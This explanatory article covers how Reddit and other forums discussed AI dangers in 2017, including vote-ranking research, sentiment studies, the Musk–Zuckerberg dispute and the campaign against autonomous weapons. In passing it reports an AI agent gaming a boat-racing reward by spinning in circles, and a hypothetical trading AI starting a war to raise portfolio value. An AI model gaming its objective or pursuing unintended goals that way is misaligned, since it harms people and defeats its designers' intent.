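# How Reddit discussed the dangers of AI in 2017: Musk against Zuckerberg, killer robots and Universal Paperclips

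## Reddit in 2017 and what is known of its talk about AI

In the second half of 2017, four events brought the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) to a mass audience. In July, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, quarrelled publicly with Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg over how dangerous AI is. In August, an open letter to the United Nations warned about autonomous weapons. The browser game Universal Paperclips, in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips, came out in October, and Slaughterbots, a short film about killer drones, followed in November. The public argued over such things on Reddit, among other places. Reddit is an American website where users post links and text for others to vote on and discuss. *Reddit Is Valued at Almost $2 Billion After its Latest Funding* (Huddleston, 2017) reported that the site had more than 300 million monthly users at the end of July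 2017.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) uses "AI existential safety" for the work of preventing AI from posing such risks. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Such a system could do damage without being hostile if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers or users did not intend. The paperclip game plays out an extreme case. Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to do harm. The system may then work exactly as designed, as the drones in Slaughterbots do. The phrase "fear of AI" covers fear of both superintelligence and armed drones, though someone who dismisses the first may still be quite frightened of the second.

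### How a story travels

Reddit consists of subreddits, topic forums with names in the form r/Name, each with its own volunteer moderators and rules. A user submits a link or a piece of text to one of them, and any logged-in user can vote it up or down. The score that Reddit shows is roughly the upvotes minus the downvotes. It is only rough because Reddit blurs the counts to frustrate spammers, a practice that Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, had to correct for when collecting voting data in 2014. Stoddard also gives the rule that ordered posts within a subreddit at that time:

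$$\log(u - d) - \frac{\text{age}}{750}$$

Here $u$ and $d$ are the upvotes and downvotes, and age is the number of minutes since submission. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 net vote to 10 lifts a post as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so early votes matter far more than late ones. A post's rank falls as it ages. With a logarithm to base 10, a post with 1,000 net votes ranks level with a new post that has 100 after twelve and a half hours (750 minutes), and with a new post that has 10 after twenty-five hours, so a story had about a day to catch on.

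A post that did well in its own subreddit could also appear on a page that drew from the whole site. Until early 2017, visitors without an account saw posts from a set of default subreddits that Reddit's staff had picked. In February 2017 Reddit replaced this with r/popular, as Engadget's *Reddit mixes up its front page with new 'r/Popular' subreddit* (2017) reported. The new page drew on most of the site but left out adult forums, forums that had opted out, and forums that many users filtered from their own feeds. Logged-in users still landed on posts from the subreddits they subscribed to. So in the summer of 2017 a thread about killer robots might reach millions of people outside its subreddit, or only the few thousand who subscribed to it.

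The ranking rule for r/popular is proprietary. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to infer it by recording the top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023. In their sample of 10,000 posts, a post with twice as many comments as an otherwise similar one had about 92% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later. Recent votes also helped a post stay there, as did a high proportion of toxic or removed comments, though much less. The rule may have been different in 2017. If it was at all similar, posts that started arguments reached more people than posts that readers upvoted without commenting.

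Reddit ranks comments differently, putting the most popular first regardless of age, according to *Expressing Trust with Temporal Frequency of User Interaction in Online Communities* (2019). A reader who looks only at the top of a thread sees the comments voters liked best and may miss any dissent further down.

### Why a high score is not agreement

The best evidence on how to interpret Reddit votes comes from *Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017). It studied 309 registered users who installed a browser extension that logged their every click, page load and vote on the site from August 2015 to July 2016. The participants voted on 41,540 posts. In 73% of these cases, they had opened neither the linked content nor the comments, so they were in effect voting on the headline. They were also about four times as likely to interact with the top post on a page as with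 the tenth.

Luck in early votes compounds this. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes an experiment in which a single upvote from the researchers raised a post's final score, mainly by making the post more visible. It also notes that most votes on Reddit are upvotes, and that the site's etiquette discourages downvotes except for things such as spam and off-topic posts. A user who followed that etiquette and thought Musk was talking nonsense would leave a post about him alone, or perhaps upvote it because they wanted an argument about it.

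Scores do partly reflect a post's appeal, however. Stoddard estimated how many votes each post would have received if every post had been shown to the same number of people, and found that most high-scoring posts would still have scored well. But a high score shows only that voters wanted to see a post, not that they believed it. A low score is even less informative, since the same item can fail several times before it succeeds. Stoddard cites Gilbert, who found that more than half of the popular images on Reddit were resubmissions, some of which had received no upvotes the first time.

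Vote counts also leave out people who read without voting. About half of the participants in the browser study voted in less than 1% of their interactions with the site, and these were volunteers with accounts; visitors without accounts cannot vote. Stoddard points out that when a post has five votes, nobody outside the company can tell whether five people saw it or five hundred. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, acknowledged a similar problem in December 2025, when he announced that the company would retire r/popular as a default feed. According to The Express Tribune's *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds* (2025), he complained that the page mainly showed what the most active users favoured.

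### The forums where AI danger came up

The large general forums were r/technology and r/Futurology. When Reddit still had default subreddits, the Daily Dot reported that r/Futurology had been made one, at a time when r/technology had lost that status. Every newcomer saw posts from the default forums, and the most recent additions had grown considerably. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) found that, after the launch of ChatGPT, comments on r/technology were mostly about technical advances, while those on r/Futurology were more about what AI would do to society. It's plausible that the forums already differed in this way in 2017, but the study only covers later comments.

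Practitioners had r/MachineLearning, which The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning* describes as a forum for data scientists and machine learning engineers. The subreddit's current notice directs beginners elsewhere and discussion of artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-level ability) to r/singularity.

r/ControlProblem is a small forum about how to keep a superintelligent AI beneficial to humanity. A snapshot of its page from about 2025 shows 21,816 subscribers, against roughly 3.1 million members for r/MachineLearning in recent figures. (Heise's *More personalization* reports that Reddit is replacing subscriber counts with weekly visits because the counts indicate little beyond a forum's age.) Under the posting rules in the snapshot, newcomers must read an introduction to the subject before they post, and posts that dismiss the problem are unwelcome. If similar rules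 applied in 2017, broad agreement in r/ControlProblem that AI might kill everyone is partly a product of moderation, and a count of opinions there would be a very poor guide to opinion on Reddit as a whole.

Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research papers, lists nine posts in eight subreddits in 2017 about *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a May 2017 survey of AI researchers. Three appeared on 25 May, in r/ControlProblem, a forum on artificial general intelligence and a general AI forum. Three more followed the next day, in r/Futurology, a forum on automation and a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). The paper was posted to r/Futurology again on 30 May, to a forum for readers of the rationalist website Less Wrong in mid-June, and to a computer science forum in September.

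A single account made three of the nine posts, so the number of posts overstates how many people shared the survey. Neither r/technology nor r/MachineLearning is on the list, though Altmetric could easily have missed a post there that linked to a news story about the survey instead of the paper. Altmetric records no scores or comments, so the list shows where people posted the survey but not how others reacted to it.

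### What the large counts show

The biggest measurement that covers 2017 is *Emotional talk about robotic technologies on Reddit*, by Savela, Garcia and colleagues (2021). In March 2019 they searched Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit, for comments that contained any of six terms, including "robot", "bot" and "AI". They removed duplicates and 71,270 comments that had matched only because they contained "AIN'T" in capitals. This left 2,821,614 comments that mentioned AI, dating from January 2006 to 31 October 2018.

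Use of the term accelerated over the period, and almost 89% of the AI comments date from after 2013. They average roughly half a million a year, and 2017 probably had more because the trend was upwards. The six terms combined appeared most often in r/AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum with no special focus on technology.

Savela and colleagues measured tone with VADER, a program that scores a text from the emotional value of its words. It classed 57% of the AI comments as positive, 34% as negative and the rest as neutral. Of the comments that mentioned bots, 64% were positive and 19% negative. Comments were about 18 percentage points more likely to be classed as positive when a further tenth of their words concerned money, and about 8 points less likely when a further tenth concerned power. Savela and colleagues read the result for power as a sign that people feel threatened by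 a loss of human control over the technology. They may be right, but words about power also appear in complaints about governments, employers and Facebook.

How far can one trust the scores? The team had 539 people rate a sample of 500 comments on robots and AI. Software and humans agreed on whether a comment was positive in 61% of cases, which is only fair agreement once one allows for chance. There is a deeper difficulty, which better software would not remove. A comment that calls Slaughterbots a brilliant film will tend to score as positive even if its writer lay awake afterwards. One that calls Musk's warnings stupid will tend to score as negative, although its writer isn't worried at all. Tone attaches to words, whereas fear has an object, and the object could be unemployment, armed drones, superintelligence or the behaviour of a computer opponent in a strategy game, which players also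 call "the AI". (Comments heavy in leisure vocabulary were in fact among the most positive.)

For 2017, the study gives one point on a rising yearly curve. Its tone figures pool almost thirteen years, and the team deliberately avoided monthly and daily counts, leaving the effect of particular events to later research. The study therefore cannot show whether the discussion was more anxious in July 2017 than in June.

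A second paper from largely the same group looked at posts instead of comments. Savela, Pellert and colleagues (2025), in *Affective, cognitive, and contextual cues in Reddit posts on artificial intelligence*, ran automated text analysis on 455,634 posts from 2005 to 2018. They found that the language was more analytical than emotional and that users engaged more with the analytical posts. This counts slightly against the picture of Reddit as a place where panic about AI spreads fastest. The evidence is weak because the case for existential risk is usually made as a chain of reasoning, so a calm post arguing that AI could kill everyone would count as analytical. The result again covers the whole period, not 2017 alone.

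Yang, Han and Diesner (2025), in *Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit*, come closer to showing what people talked about. They used topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together, on 26 AI-related subreddits from 2005 to early 2023, and sorted the topics by how they rose and fell. Self-driving cars were a vanishing topic and the replacement of workers an emerging one. "Civilization and AI", the label nearest to existential risk, was resurgent, meaning that it had faded and come back. Most emerging and resurgent topics were associated with discussions that were deeper, more dispersed or more controversial. The classification covers eighteen years and does not establish that the earlier peak of "Civilization and AI" came in the summer or autumn of 2017. The sample of AI forums also leaves out r/AskReddit, where much of the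 casual talk took place.

Other studies suggest that much of Reddit's concern about AI has been about jobs. Ocal and Crowston (2024), in *Framing and Feelings on Social Media*, analysed 998 posts and 16,611 comments on intelligent machines and work, and found the general attitude slightly positive and curiosity the most common emotion. *AI as a threat?* (2025) followed 72 forums for particular occupations, from actuaries to firefighters, between 2009 and 2024 and found fear of displacement alongside growing use of AI at work. Because both studies were limited to work, they don't show how often people worried about jobs compared with extinction. Counts of posts may also understate concern. In a later study of talk about generative AI, described in Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, the researchers caution that ethical concerns may have looked rare because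 people on social media write mostly about whether something works.

Chan and colleagues, who also used Pushshift, found that some comments had disappeared before the archive could save them, presumably because a moderator or a bot had removed them. Insults and rule-breaking posts are the most likely to be removed, so the archived discussion may be more polite than the original. In a forum with rules like those of r/ControlProblem, the missing comments could include the blunt dismissals. The archive also includes posts by automated accounts, and discarding duplicates removes only some of them.

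A study of newspaper readers, Boran's *'I, for one, welcome our robot overlords'*, fits the dates much better. It took the most-commented science articles about AI on The Guardian's website from September to November 2017, which had 646, 1,108 and 922 comments. Boran planned to compare the comments with the articles and look at how readers replied to one another, to judge whether a comment section can work as a place for public deliberation. This design avoids two of the problems with studying Reddit, because every comment belongs to a known article and the sample is small enough for a person to read and catch the jokes. A program that scores words one by one would probably count "welcome" in Boran's title as positive and miss the joke. But Boran's conference abstract reports no findings, and readers of a British newspaper's science pages differ from the users of r/Futurology.

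## The quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg, July 2017

The first of the four events began on 15 July 2017, when Musk spoke to US state governors at a meeting of their association in Providence, Rhode Island. When Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked whether robots were going to take everybody's jobs, Musk turned to a bigger concern. He called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and asked for regulation before anything went wrong, according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. Fortune (2017), which covered the speech the same day, described him as unusually subdued.

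On Sunday 23 July, Zuckerberg took questions from Facebook users in a live video while he smoked meat in his back garden. A viewer asked what he thought of Musk's fears. Zuckerberg said he was optimistic and called it "pretty irresponsible" for people to "drum up these doomsday scenarios" (Lui, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*).

Musk answered on Twitter early on Tuesday 25 July: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes one such conversation. In November 2014, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner with two of Facebook's AI researchers, and the Facebook side spent the meal trying to convince Musk that he was wrong.

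On Tuesday evening Zuckerberg published a post about the promise of AI in healthcare and self-driving cars. He didn't mention Musk, but he did say that a Facebook paper had just won an award at a computer vision conference. In *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, Vanian (2017) took this as a hint that Zuckerberg's understanding was not so limited.

By June 2018, Musk's 2017 tweet insulting Zuckerberg had about 36,000 likes, while his 2014 tweet calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons had 3,115. Musk had many more followers by 2017, which explains some of the difference.

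### The case for regulating early

Musk argued that governments usually set up a regulatory agency only after a lot of bad things have happened, the public has protested, and the industry has resisted for years. He thought this had been bad but survivable for car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and contaminated food, because they harmed some people but not society as a whole. If the first serious AI disaster could end civilization, nobody would be left to write the rules afterwards. The argument holds even if such a disaster is unlikely, as long as it is irreversible and likely enough to justify the cost of an agency.

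Musk also told the governors that companies have to race to build AI because a rival that gets there first will crush them, and because shareholders would question any company that slowed down. No company can safely pause alone, even if its managers are worried, but a regulator could make them all pause until it was satisfied that going on was safe. This argument also applies to dangers much smaller than extinction. For example, the same pressure could lead carmakers to rush half-tested self-driving cars onto the roads.

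Musk proposed a modest first step. According to GeekWire, he wanted the federal government to set up an agency that would quickly "gain insight" into the threat, and in the same conversation he urged governments to cut back other regulations where they could. Working out what would satisfy such an agency later is harder. Musk held up aviation regulators as a model, but they can draw on a long record of crashes. A regulator of superintelligence would have no accidents to learn from, and by Musk's own argument it could not wait for one.

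Musk had given an example of how an AI could do so much damage in a documentary by Werner Herzog. He imagined an investment fund that tells its AI to maximize the value of a portfolio. The AI bets on defence companies and against makers of consumer goods, then starts a war. The fund's owners want money, not a war, so this is a case of misalignment. Vanian says that Musk gave the governors a similar hypothetical, and according to GeekWire he stressed that he did not think it had happened. Quillette's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, and the Importance of Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2017), a defence of Musk from 30 July, argued more generally that if an AI could modify itself, even a slight difference between its goals and ours could be disastrous.

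Metz describes a real case on a much smaller scale. OpenAI, a research lab that Musk had helped to found in 2015, trained a system to score as many points as possible in a boat-racing video game. The system scored points by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. The example shows how easily a system can satisfy the goal it was given but miss the one its designers intended. It doesn't show that a more capable system would be dangerous, the claim that Musk's critics disputed.

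### The cost of delay

Zuckerberg's best argument was about the people who would die if AI were delayed. He expected AI to make cars safer than human drivers do, and he pointed out that it was already helping to diagnose illnesses and match patients with the right drugs. The World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* (2017) quotes him as saying that anyone arguing against AI was therefore arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. According to Newsy, he added that he didn't see how people could do that "in good conscience". If a technology prevents deaths, delaying it by a year allows roughly the number of deaths it would have prevented in that year. Those deaths are predictable, while a catastrophe caused by superintelligence was, in 2017, a conjecture. On this view, people who want a delay should give some estimate of what it would prevent.

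Musk agreed that AI might save lives on the road. Metz reports that on a Tesla earnings call in 2018, he scolded the press for ignoring the deaths that self-driving technology could prevent. But Zuckerberg's conclusion follows only if slowing AI means slowing all of it. A government could restrict attempts to build superintelligence without restricting software that reads medical scans, though that line may be hard to draw in practice because the same research may serve both. Zuckerberg didn't raise this difficulty. He treated a demand for regulation as opposition to AI, even though Musk had not opposed AI.

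Musk made this misreading easy. He told the governors that "AI" needed a regulator, and in the same answer he talked about driverless transport, job losses and robots that would do everything better than people. A listener could reasonably have concluded that he wanted to slow all of it down.

### Different dangers and different dates

Zuckerberg said that any technology, including AI, can be used for good or bad, so people need to be careful about what they build and how it will be used. This is a sensible response to misuse, but it does little about a misaligned system like the one in Musk's investment fund example.

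The two men also seemed to be talking about different times. Zuckerberg's examples were products that already existed or nearly did, while Musk was worried about machines that nobody had built. In 2015, Bill Gates had suggested a way to reconcile the two views during a Reddit "Ask Me Anything", in which a guest answers users' questions. He wrote that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, and that a few decades later their intelligence would become a concern. He added that he agreed with Musk. The Ladders cited the comment in its coverage of the quarrel to decide between the two men.

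But Musk's own dates don't fit this scheme. In an earlier comment on Edge, which later disappeared from the site but survives in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, he put the risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. According to the World Economic Forum article, AI leaders generally thought computers were several decades from coming close to human intelligence, and some doubted they ever would. With several decades to spare, it makes sense to introduce the safer cars first and study the dangers in the meantime, but if the danger is five years away, an agency that starts by gathering information may already be too late. Much of the quarrel therefore depended on a forecast, and Musk gave the governors little reason to accept his. He told them he had seen the most advanced AI, which they had no way to check.

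### Researchers who thought the warnings were a distraction

Several AI researchers criticized Musk without sharing Zuckerberg's optimism. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, told Wired that he and others had tried to teach Musk the difference between real and imaginary dangers of AI, and that none of it had "made a dent". Vanian counts Domingos as an ally of Zuckerberg, but Domingos conceded in this remark that some of the dangers are real. Keefer (2017) reported in *Unregulated AI Can Be a Danger to Humanity, Elon Musk Says* that David Ha, who worked at Google's AI research group Google Brain, was more worried about people using AI to "mask unethical human activities". For example, a lender might turn down applicants unfairly and blame the software.

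Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought Musk confused science with science fiction. But Etzioni (2017), in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that there were valid concerns about weapons, jobs and privacy. Google's head of AI, John Giannandrea, complained in September of "unwarranted hype", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's AI Boss Blasts Musk's Scare Tactics on Machine Takeover*.

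These critics worried that politicians have limited attention, and that a governor thinking about robots killing people in the street would neglect privacy. Some critics also thought the fear was unscientific. At a conference in 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks told the writer Sam Harris, who was arguing for caution, that he had made the problem up. Metz explains that the insult implied nobody could prove the claim right or wrong.

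The charge of distraction is weaker than it looks. Etzioni was discussing regulation too, and an agency set up to gain insight into AI could have studied weapons and privacy along with superintelligence. Musk didn't neglect the nearer dangers either, since he signed the letter to the UN about autonomous weapons a month later. The researchers also sometimes misjudged how fast the field was moving. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI lab and had been at the 2014 dinner, said that a machine able to beat a professional at the board game Go was unlikely to exist, two weeks before Google's DeepMind lab unveiled one.

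It is harder to say how many researchers agreed with Musk. Etzioni said in 2018 that worrying about superintelligence now was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. But when a moderator at a private meeting in California in January 2017 asked nine panellists whether superintelligence was possible, eight said yes. Musk, the ninth, said no as a joke. The meeting was organized by the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks and had received $10 million from Musk, so the panel was not a random sample. The panellists who thought superintelligence was possible also may not have thought it was urgent. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, told Metz that both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were extreme. He thought the danger was decades away and wanted researchers to use the time to prepare. This was fairly close to the agency Musk had asked for, though Hassabis was much calmer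 about it.

### How readers took it

Searches of r/technology, r/Futurology and r/MachineLearning found no threads about the speech, the broadcast or the tweet, so it isn't known which man Reddit's users favoured or which arguments they voted up. The nearest evidence is *Tweeting AI* (2017), a study of posts about AI that dates from three months before the quarrel. It found that Reddit users were more optimistic about AI than Twitter users. The study covered 5,382 Reddit users, and on average a quarter of each user's latest 100 posts were about training neural networks and intelligence. These users were unusually interested in the technology, so their optimism is weak evidence of opinion on a general forum like r/AskReddit.

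A thread does survive from Slashdot, an older technology news site with a technical readership, where selected readers rate comments on a scale that goes up to 5. Slashdot's *Elon Musk Says Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of AI Is Limited* (2017) drew 318 comments, beginning on the morning of the tweet. They show how one technical audience responded to the same news, but they can't be used as a substitute for comments on Reddit.

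Many early comments were about the two men. One of the first sided with Musk, dismissing Zuckerberg as a "glorified webmaster", and a reply rated 5 called Musk a businessman who liked science fiction. Another comment rated 5 contrasted Musk's work on transport with Zuckerberg's profits from personal data. Somebody defended Zuckerberg as a decent programmer whose old competition entries were still online. Others speculated about motives, and one suggested that Zuckerberg might understand the dangers but not want them to get in the way of making money.

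Expertise is relevant here, because Musk had made it the issue in the tweet and when he told the governors what he had seen, and because a reader who can't assess a forecast may sensibly ask who is making it. But people don't learn much about when superintelligence will arrive by building rockets or running a social network, and a profit motive doesn't make a claim false.

Better arguments appeared further down. One user objected that nobody had any idea how to build human-like AI, and that Google's Go program could play only Go. The main reply was that nobody knew how far off such an AI was either, that a system could be dangerous without matching humans at everything, and that the time to work on safety was before it arrived. Readers gave both comments the top rating of 5. Another user recalled a professor who used to say that AI had been just around the corner for forty years. Someone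 replied that forty years of bad predictions prove that people can't predict when AI will arrive, not that it is a long way off. Another user pointed out that bacteria kill people without being clever or wanting to. Few press reports on the quarrel went into this much depth.

### Zuckerberg's turn to superintelligence

By 2025 Zuckerberg was trying to build the kind of AI that Musk had warned about. His company, by then called Meta, recruited AI researchers for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. On the discussion site Tildes, a user posted *Shouldn't somebody stop "Meta Superintelligence Labs"?*, calling Zuckerberg a "noted smoked meats enthusiast" and asking who was responsible for preventing him from controlling a machine that could outsmart all his enemies and Zuckerberg himself.

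The meaning of "superintelligence" may have changed. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025), a list that features Zuckerberg, joked that billionaires had redefined the word to mean "smart glasses". If Zuckerberg means only that, his position has changed less since 2017 than his lab's name suggests, and he is still promising useful products. If he means it in the older sense, he has joined a project that Musk began before him. Metz writes that when Musk helped found OpenAI, its explicit goal was to create superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control.

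## The letter to the UN and the Slaughterbots film, August to November 2017

A month after telling the governors that AI could end civilization, Musk signed a letter to the UN about a more immediate danger, lethal autonomous weapons. Once someone switches them on, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Warfare* (2026), an overview of the subject, lists the main objections: nobody may be accountable for a wrongful killing, the weapons may not fit the rules of just war, and many people think it wrong for a machine to take a human life.

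In late 2013, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), the countries in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to consider autonomous weapons. Three years later, 123 countries agreed to begin formal talks, and 19 of them already wanted an outright ban. A new group of government experts was due to start meeting on Monday 21 August 2017. The meeting was cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions to the UN, and the talks were postponed to November.

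Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, released the letter that same Monday at the opening of a large AI conference in Melbourne. It was still Sunday in America, so many reports give the date as 20 August. The letter was signed by 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries. Walsh had helped organize a similar letter in 2015, which more than 20,000 people eventually signed, including over 3,100 researchers in AI and robotics. He told IEEE Spectrum (*Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*) that he now wanted to show that industry shared the researchers' concerns. He also wanted people to be angry that the talks had stalled for lack of a few hundred thousand dollars.

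### What the founders asked for

The founders welcomed the expert group, offered it technical advice, and asked governments to prevent an arms race and protect civilians, but the letter doesn't use the word "ban". They warned of a "third revolution in warfare", with conflicts fought faster than humans can comprehend, and of weapons that terrorists might use or hackers might take over. They ended by asking governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

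The press release, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), went further than the letter and said the founders were urging the UN to "ban their use internationally". Most headlines followed the release. Morris (2017) observed that the letter was "more circumspect", although his own article was headlined *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*. Two days later, Simonite's *Sorry, Banning 'Killer Robots' Just Isn't Practical* (2017) called the headlines about a ban misleading.

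They were partly right, because Walsh did want a ban, and so did Ryan Gariepy of the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics, who was the first to sign. But the letter shows only that 116 founders wanted governments to do something. A vague request is easier to sign, and some of them might have accepted much less than a ban.

Headline writers also presented Musk as the letter's leader. James Madison University's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for outright ban of killer robots* (2017) preserves the Guardian's version, and Human Rights Watch (2017) described the letter as coming "from Elon Musk and 115 Others". Musk was by far the most famous signatory, so this probably helped publicity, but it also tied the letter to his more disputed views. Gariepy had tried to separate the two subjects by saying that autonomous weapons were nearly here, unlike other forms of AI that were still science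 fiction. Conn's *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (2017) also lists Demis Hassabis of DeepMind as a signatory, although Hassabis thought Musk's view of superintelligence was extreme.

### Could a ban work?

Reddit users had a good opportunity to discuss the letter on 23 August, when Paul Scharre and Gregory Allen of the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) were due to answer questions in r/artificial, according to CNAS's *Reddit AMA* (2017). Searches found neither that thread nor any other Reddit thread about the letter or the film, so the reaction there is unknown. The tone figures from Savela and colleagues can't show it either, because they pool comments from many years.

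The news drew 214 comments on Slashdot, a technology site whose readers had also argued about Musk and Zuckerberg. The thread, *Elon Musk Backs Call For A Global Ban On Killer Robots*, contains most of the serious arguments about a ban, along with many jokes, including one that Tesla had already built and sold a killer robot.

One commenter thought a ban was a great idea but totally unworkable. Some countries hid their nuclear programmes for years, the commenter argued, even though nuclear weapons need rare materials and huge plants and give off radiation, so how would anyone stop North Korea from writing software? Gariepy told IEEE Spectrum that he had not found a defining feature of fully autonomous weapons that an outsider could easily check. The South Korean SGR-A1 sentry gun shows the difficulty. A Slashdot user said that it needs a human's permission to fire, and wondered how hard it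 would be to bypass that step. Ball (2017), in *We can't ban killer robots*, cited the same gun as an autonomous weapon that arguably existed already, and thought the letter therefore came too late.

Others expected rivals to build the weapons regardless of any agreement they had signed. More than a dozen countries were already developing them, according to a Human Rights Watch estimate in the news story that opened the thread. A user compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Another user replied that a ban changes the payoffs. North Korea had built nuclear weapons despite the rules against them, but it had faced sanctions as a result, and the rules may have deterred many other countries.

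A little algebra helps to show what the two sides disagreed about. Suppose that a country would gain $A$ by secretly building the weapons, that others would catch it with probability $p$, and that being caught would cost it $S$. If it cares only about these things, it will obey the ban when

$$pS > A$$

People who called a ban unenforceable thought $p$ was close to zero. Those who said rivals would build the weapons anyway thought $A$ was very large, and even larger for a country that expected others to cheat.

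The precedent people cited most was chemical weapons. A Slashdot user pointed out that a few countries break the ban on them, but most obey it, and far fewer people die from gas as a result. Somebody replied that gas had never worked well against trained troops, so armies gave up little by renouncing it. Autonomous weapons might be precise, and might be the only defence against other autonomous weapons. In terms of the inequality, $A$ was small for gas and could be large for robots. This is a good objection, and the success of the chemical weapons treaty doesn't answer it.

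Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who campaigned for a ban, used the precedent more carefully in an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He accepted that anyone can find recipes for chemical weapons on the web, but argued that the chemical weapons treaty works because it keeps large quantities off the market. Chemical companies have to find out who their customers are and report big orders, and Russell wanted drone makers to do the same. He thought the biological weapons treaty was weaker because it lacked verification and put no such duties on industry. Russell had spent more than a decade working on verification for the nuclear test ban treaty.

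His argument raises $p$, but only for mass production, since a factory that makes a million armed drones is much harder to hide than a piece of code. A ban would do less to stop an army from adding autonomy to a few hundred expensive aircraft. Russell seems to have accepted this, because he told Crowder that a treaty might cover only weapons aimed at people and exclude submarine warfare and aerial combat. The chemical precedent supports such a partial ban much better than a full one.

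As a fallback, Gariepy suggested that weapons could carry tamper-proof records of who authorized an attack, so that a court could hold that person responsible. He also suggested that the UN talks might at least establish that decent countries don't fight this way. Mary-Anne Williams, an Australian roboticist who had signed the 2015 letter, worried that a ban could leave her country without defensive robots against an enemy that ignored it. But she also thought leaders would start wars more readily if most of the casualties were machines.

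The wider public was less divided. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a 2018 Ipsos poll in which 61% of people across 28 countries opposed fully autonomous weapons. In a YouGov poll of ten EU countries the next year, 73% wanted their governments to work towards an international ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for both polls, and neither figure shows whether people expected a ban to work.

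### The film

Russell thought the campaigners were failing to explain themselves. He told Crowder about a meeting with a very senior US defence official, who assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the runaway AI in the Terminator films. But Russell had come to talk about people using the weapons to kill other people. He wrote a one-page outline for a short film, and a production company replaced most of it. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the January meeting on superintelligence, paid for the film.

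Slaughterbots lasts just under eight minutes and opens with a product launch. The head of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, shows the audience a drone that fits in his palm. It dodges when he tries to catch it, then recognizes the face of a mannequin and blows a hole in its skull with a small explosive charge. The audience applauds. In the pitch, which The Next Web quotes, he complains that human soldiers "get emotional, disobey orders, aim high" and proposes letting the weapons make the decisions instead.

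Unknown attackers then use the drones to kill politicians, choosing victims by criteria programmed in advance. The Guardian's *‘Machines set loose to slaughter’* (2020) describes a later scene in which two men open a white van in a field and a swarm flies out. The drones enter a college classroom through its windows and vents and attack the students. At the end, Russell appears as himself and tells viewers that AI could do enormous good, even in defence, and that there is still time to prevent the future the film shows.

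The launch scene shows how autonomous weapons would allow a large attack without many people to carry it out. A soldier can fire only so many rifles, and a remotely piloted drone needs a pilot, so an attacker who wants to kill a hundred thousand people normally needs many helpers. Russell compared autonomous weapons with Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each one. If software also makes the decision to kill, the size of an attack depends only on how many drones the attacker can buy. Russell therefore called them weapons of mass destruction, even though each drone kills one person.

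*Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute*, a notice from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, is dated 12 November 2017. Russell also showed the film at that month's CCW meeting in Geneva, at an event hosted, according to Big Think, by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. By 22 December the film had over 2 million views. *Drone Swarms*, a study in the US government's publications archive, puts the total at more than 70 million across several platforms by the end of 2018. Some of those viewers must have stopped before the end, but very few arms-control campaigns reach even a hundredth as many people.

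Some viewers asked whether the film was real. *Slaughterbots Video Shows Future of Autonomous Drone Weaponry*, an article on the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, answered that it was not. The confusion was understandable, since the film opens with the address of a convincing StratoEnergetics website, and visitors had to reach its frequently asked questions to learn that the company was invented. Even the drone in the presenter's hand is computer-generated. In October 2025, a user of X, formerly Twitter, still had to point out that a video in somebody's post was footage from the film, according to Birdwatch Archive (2025).

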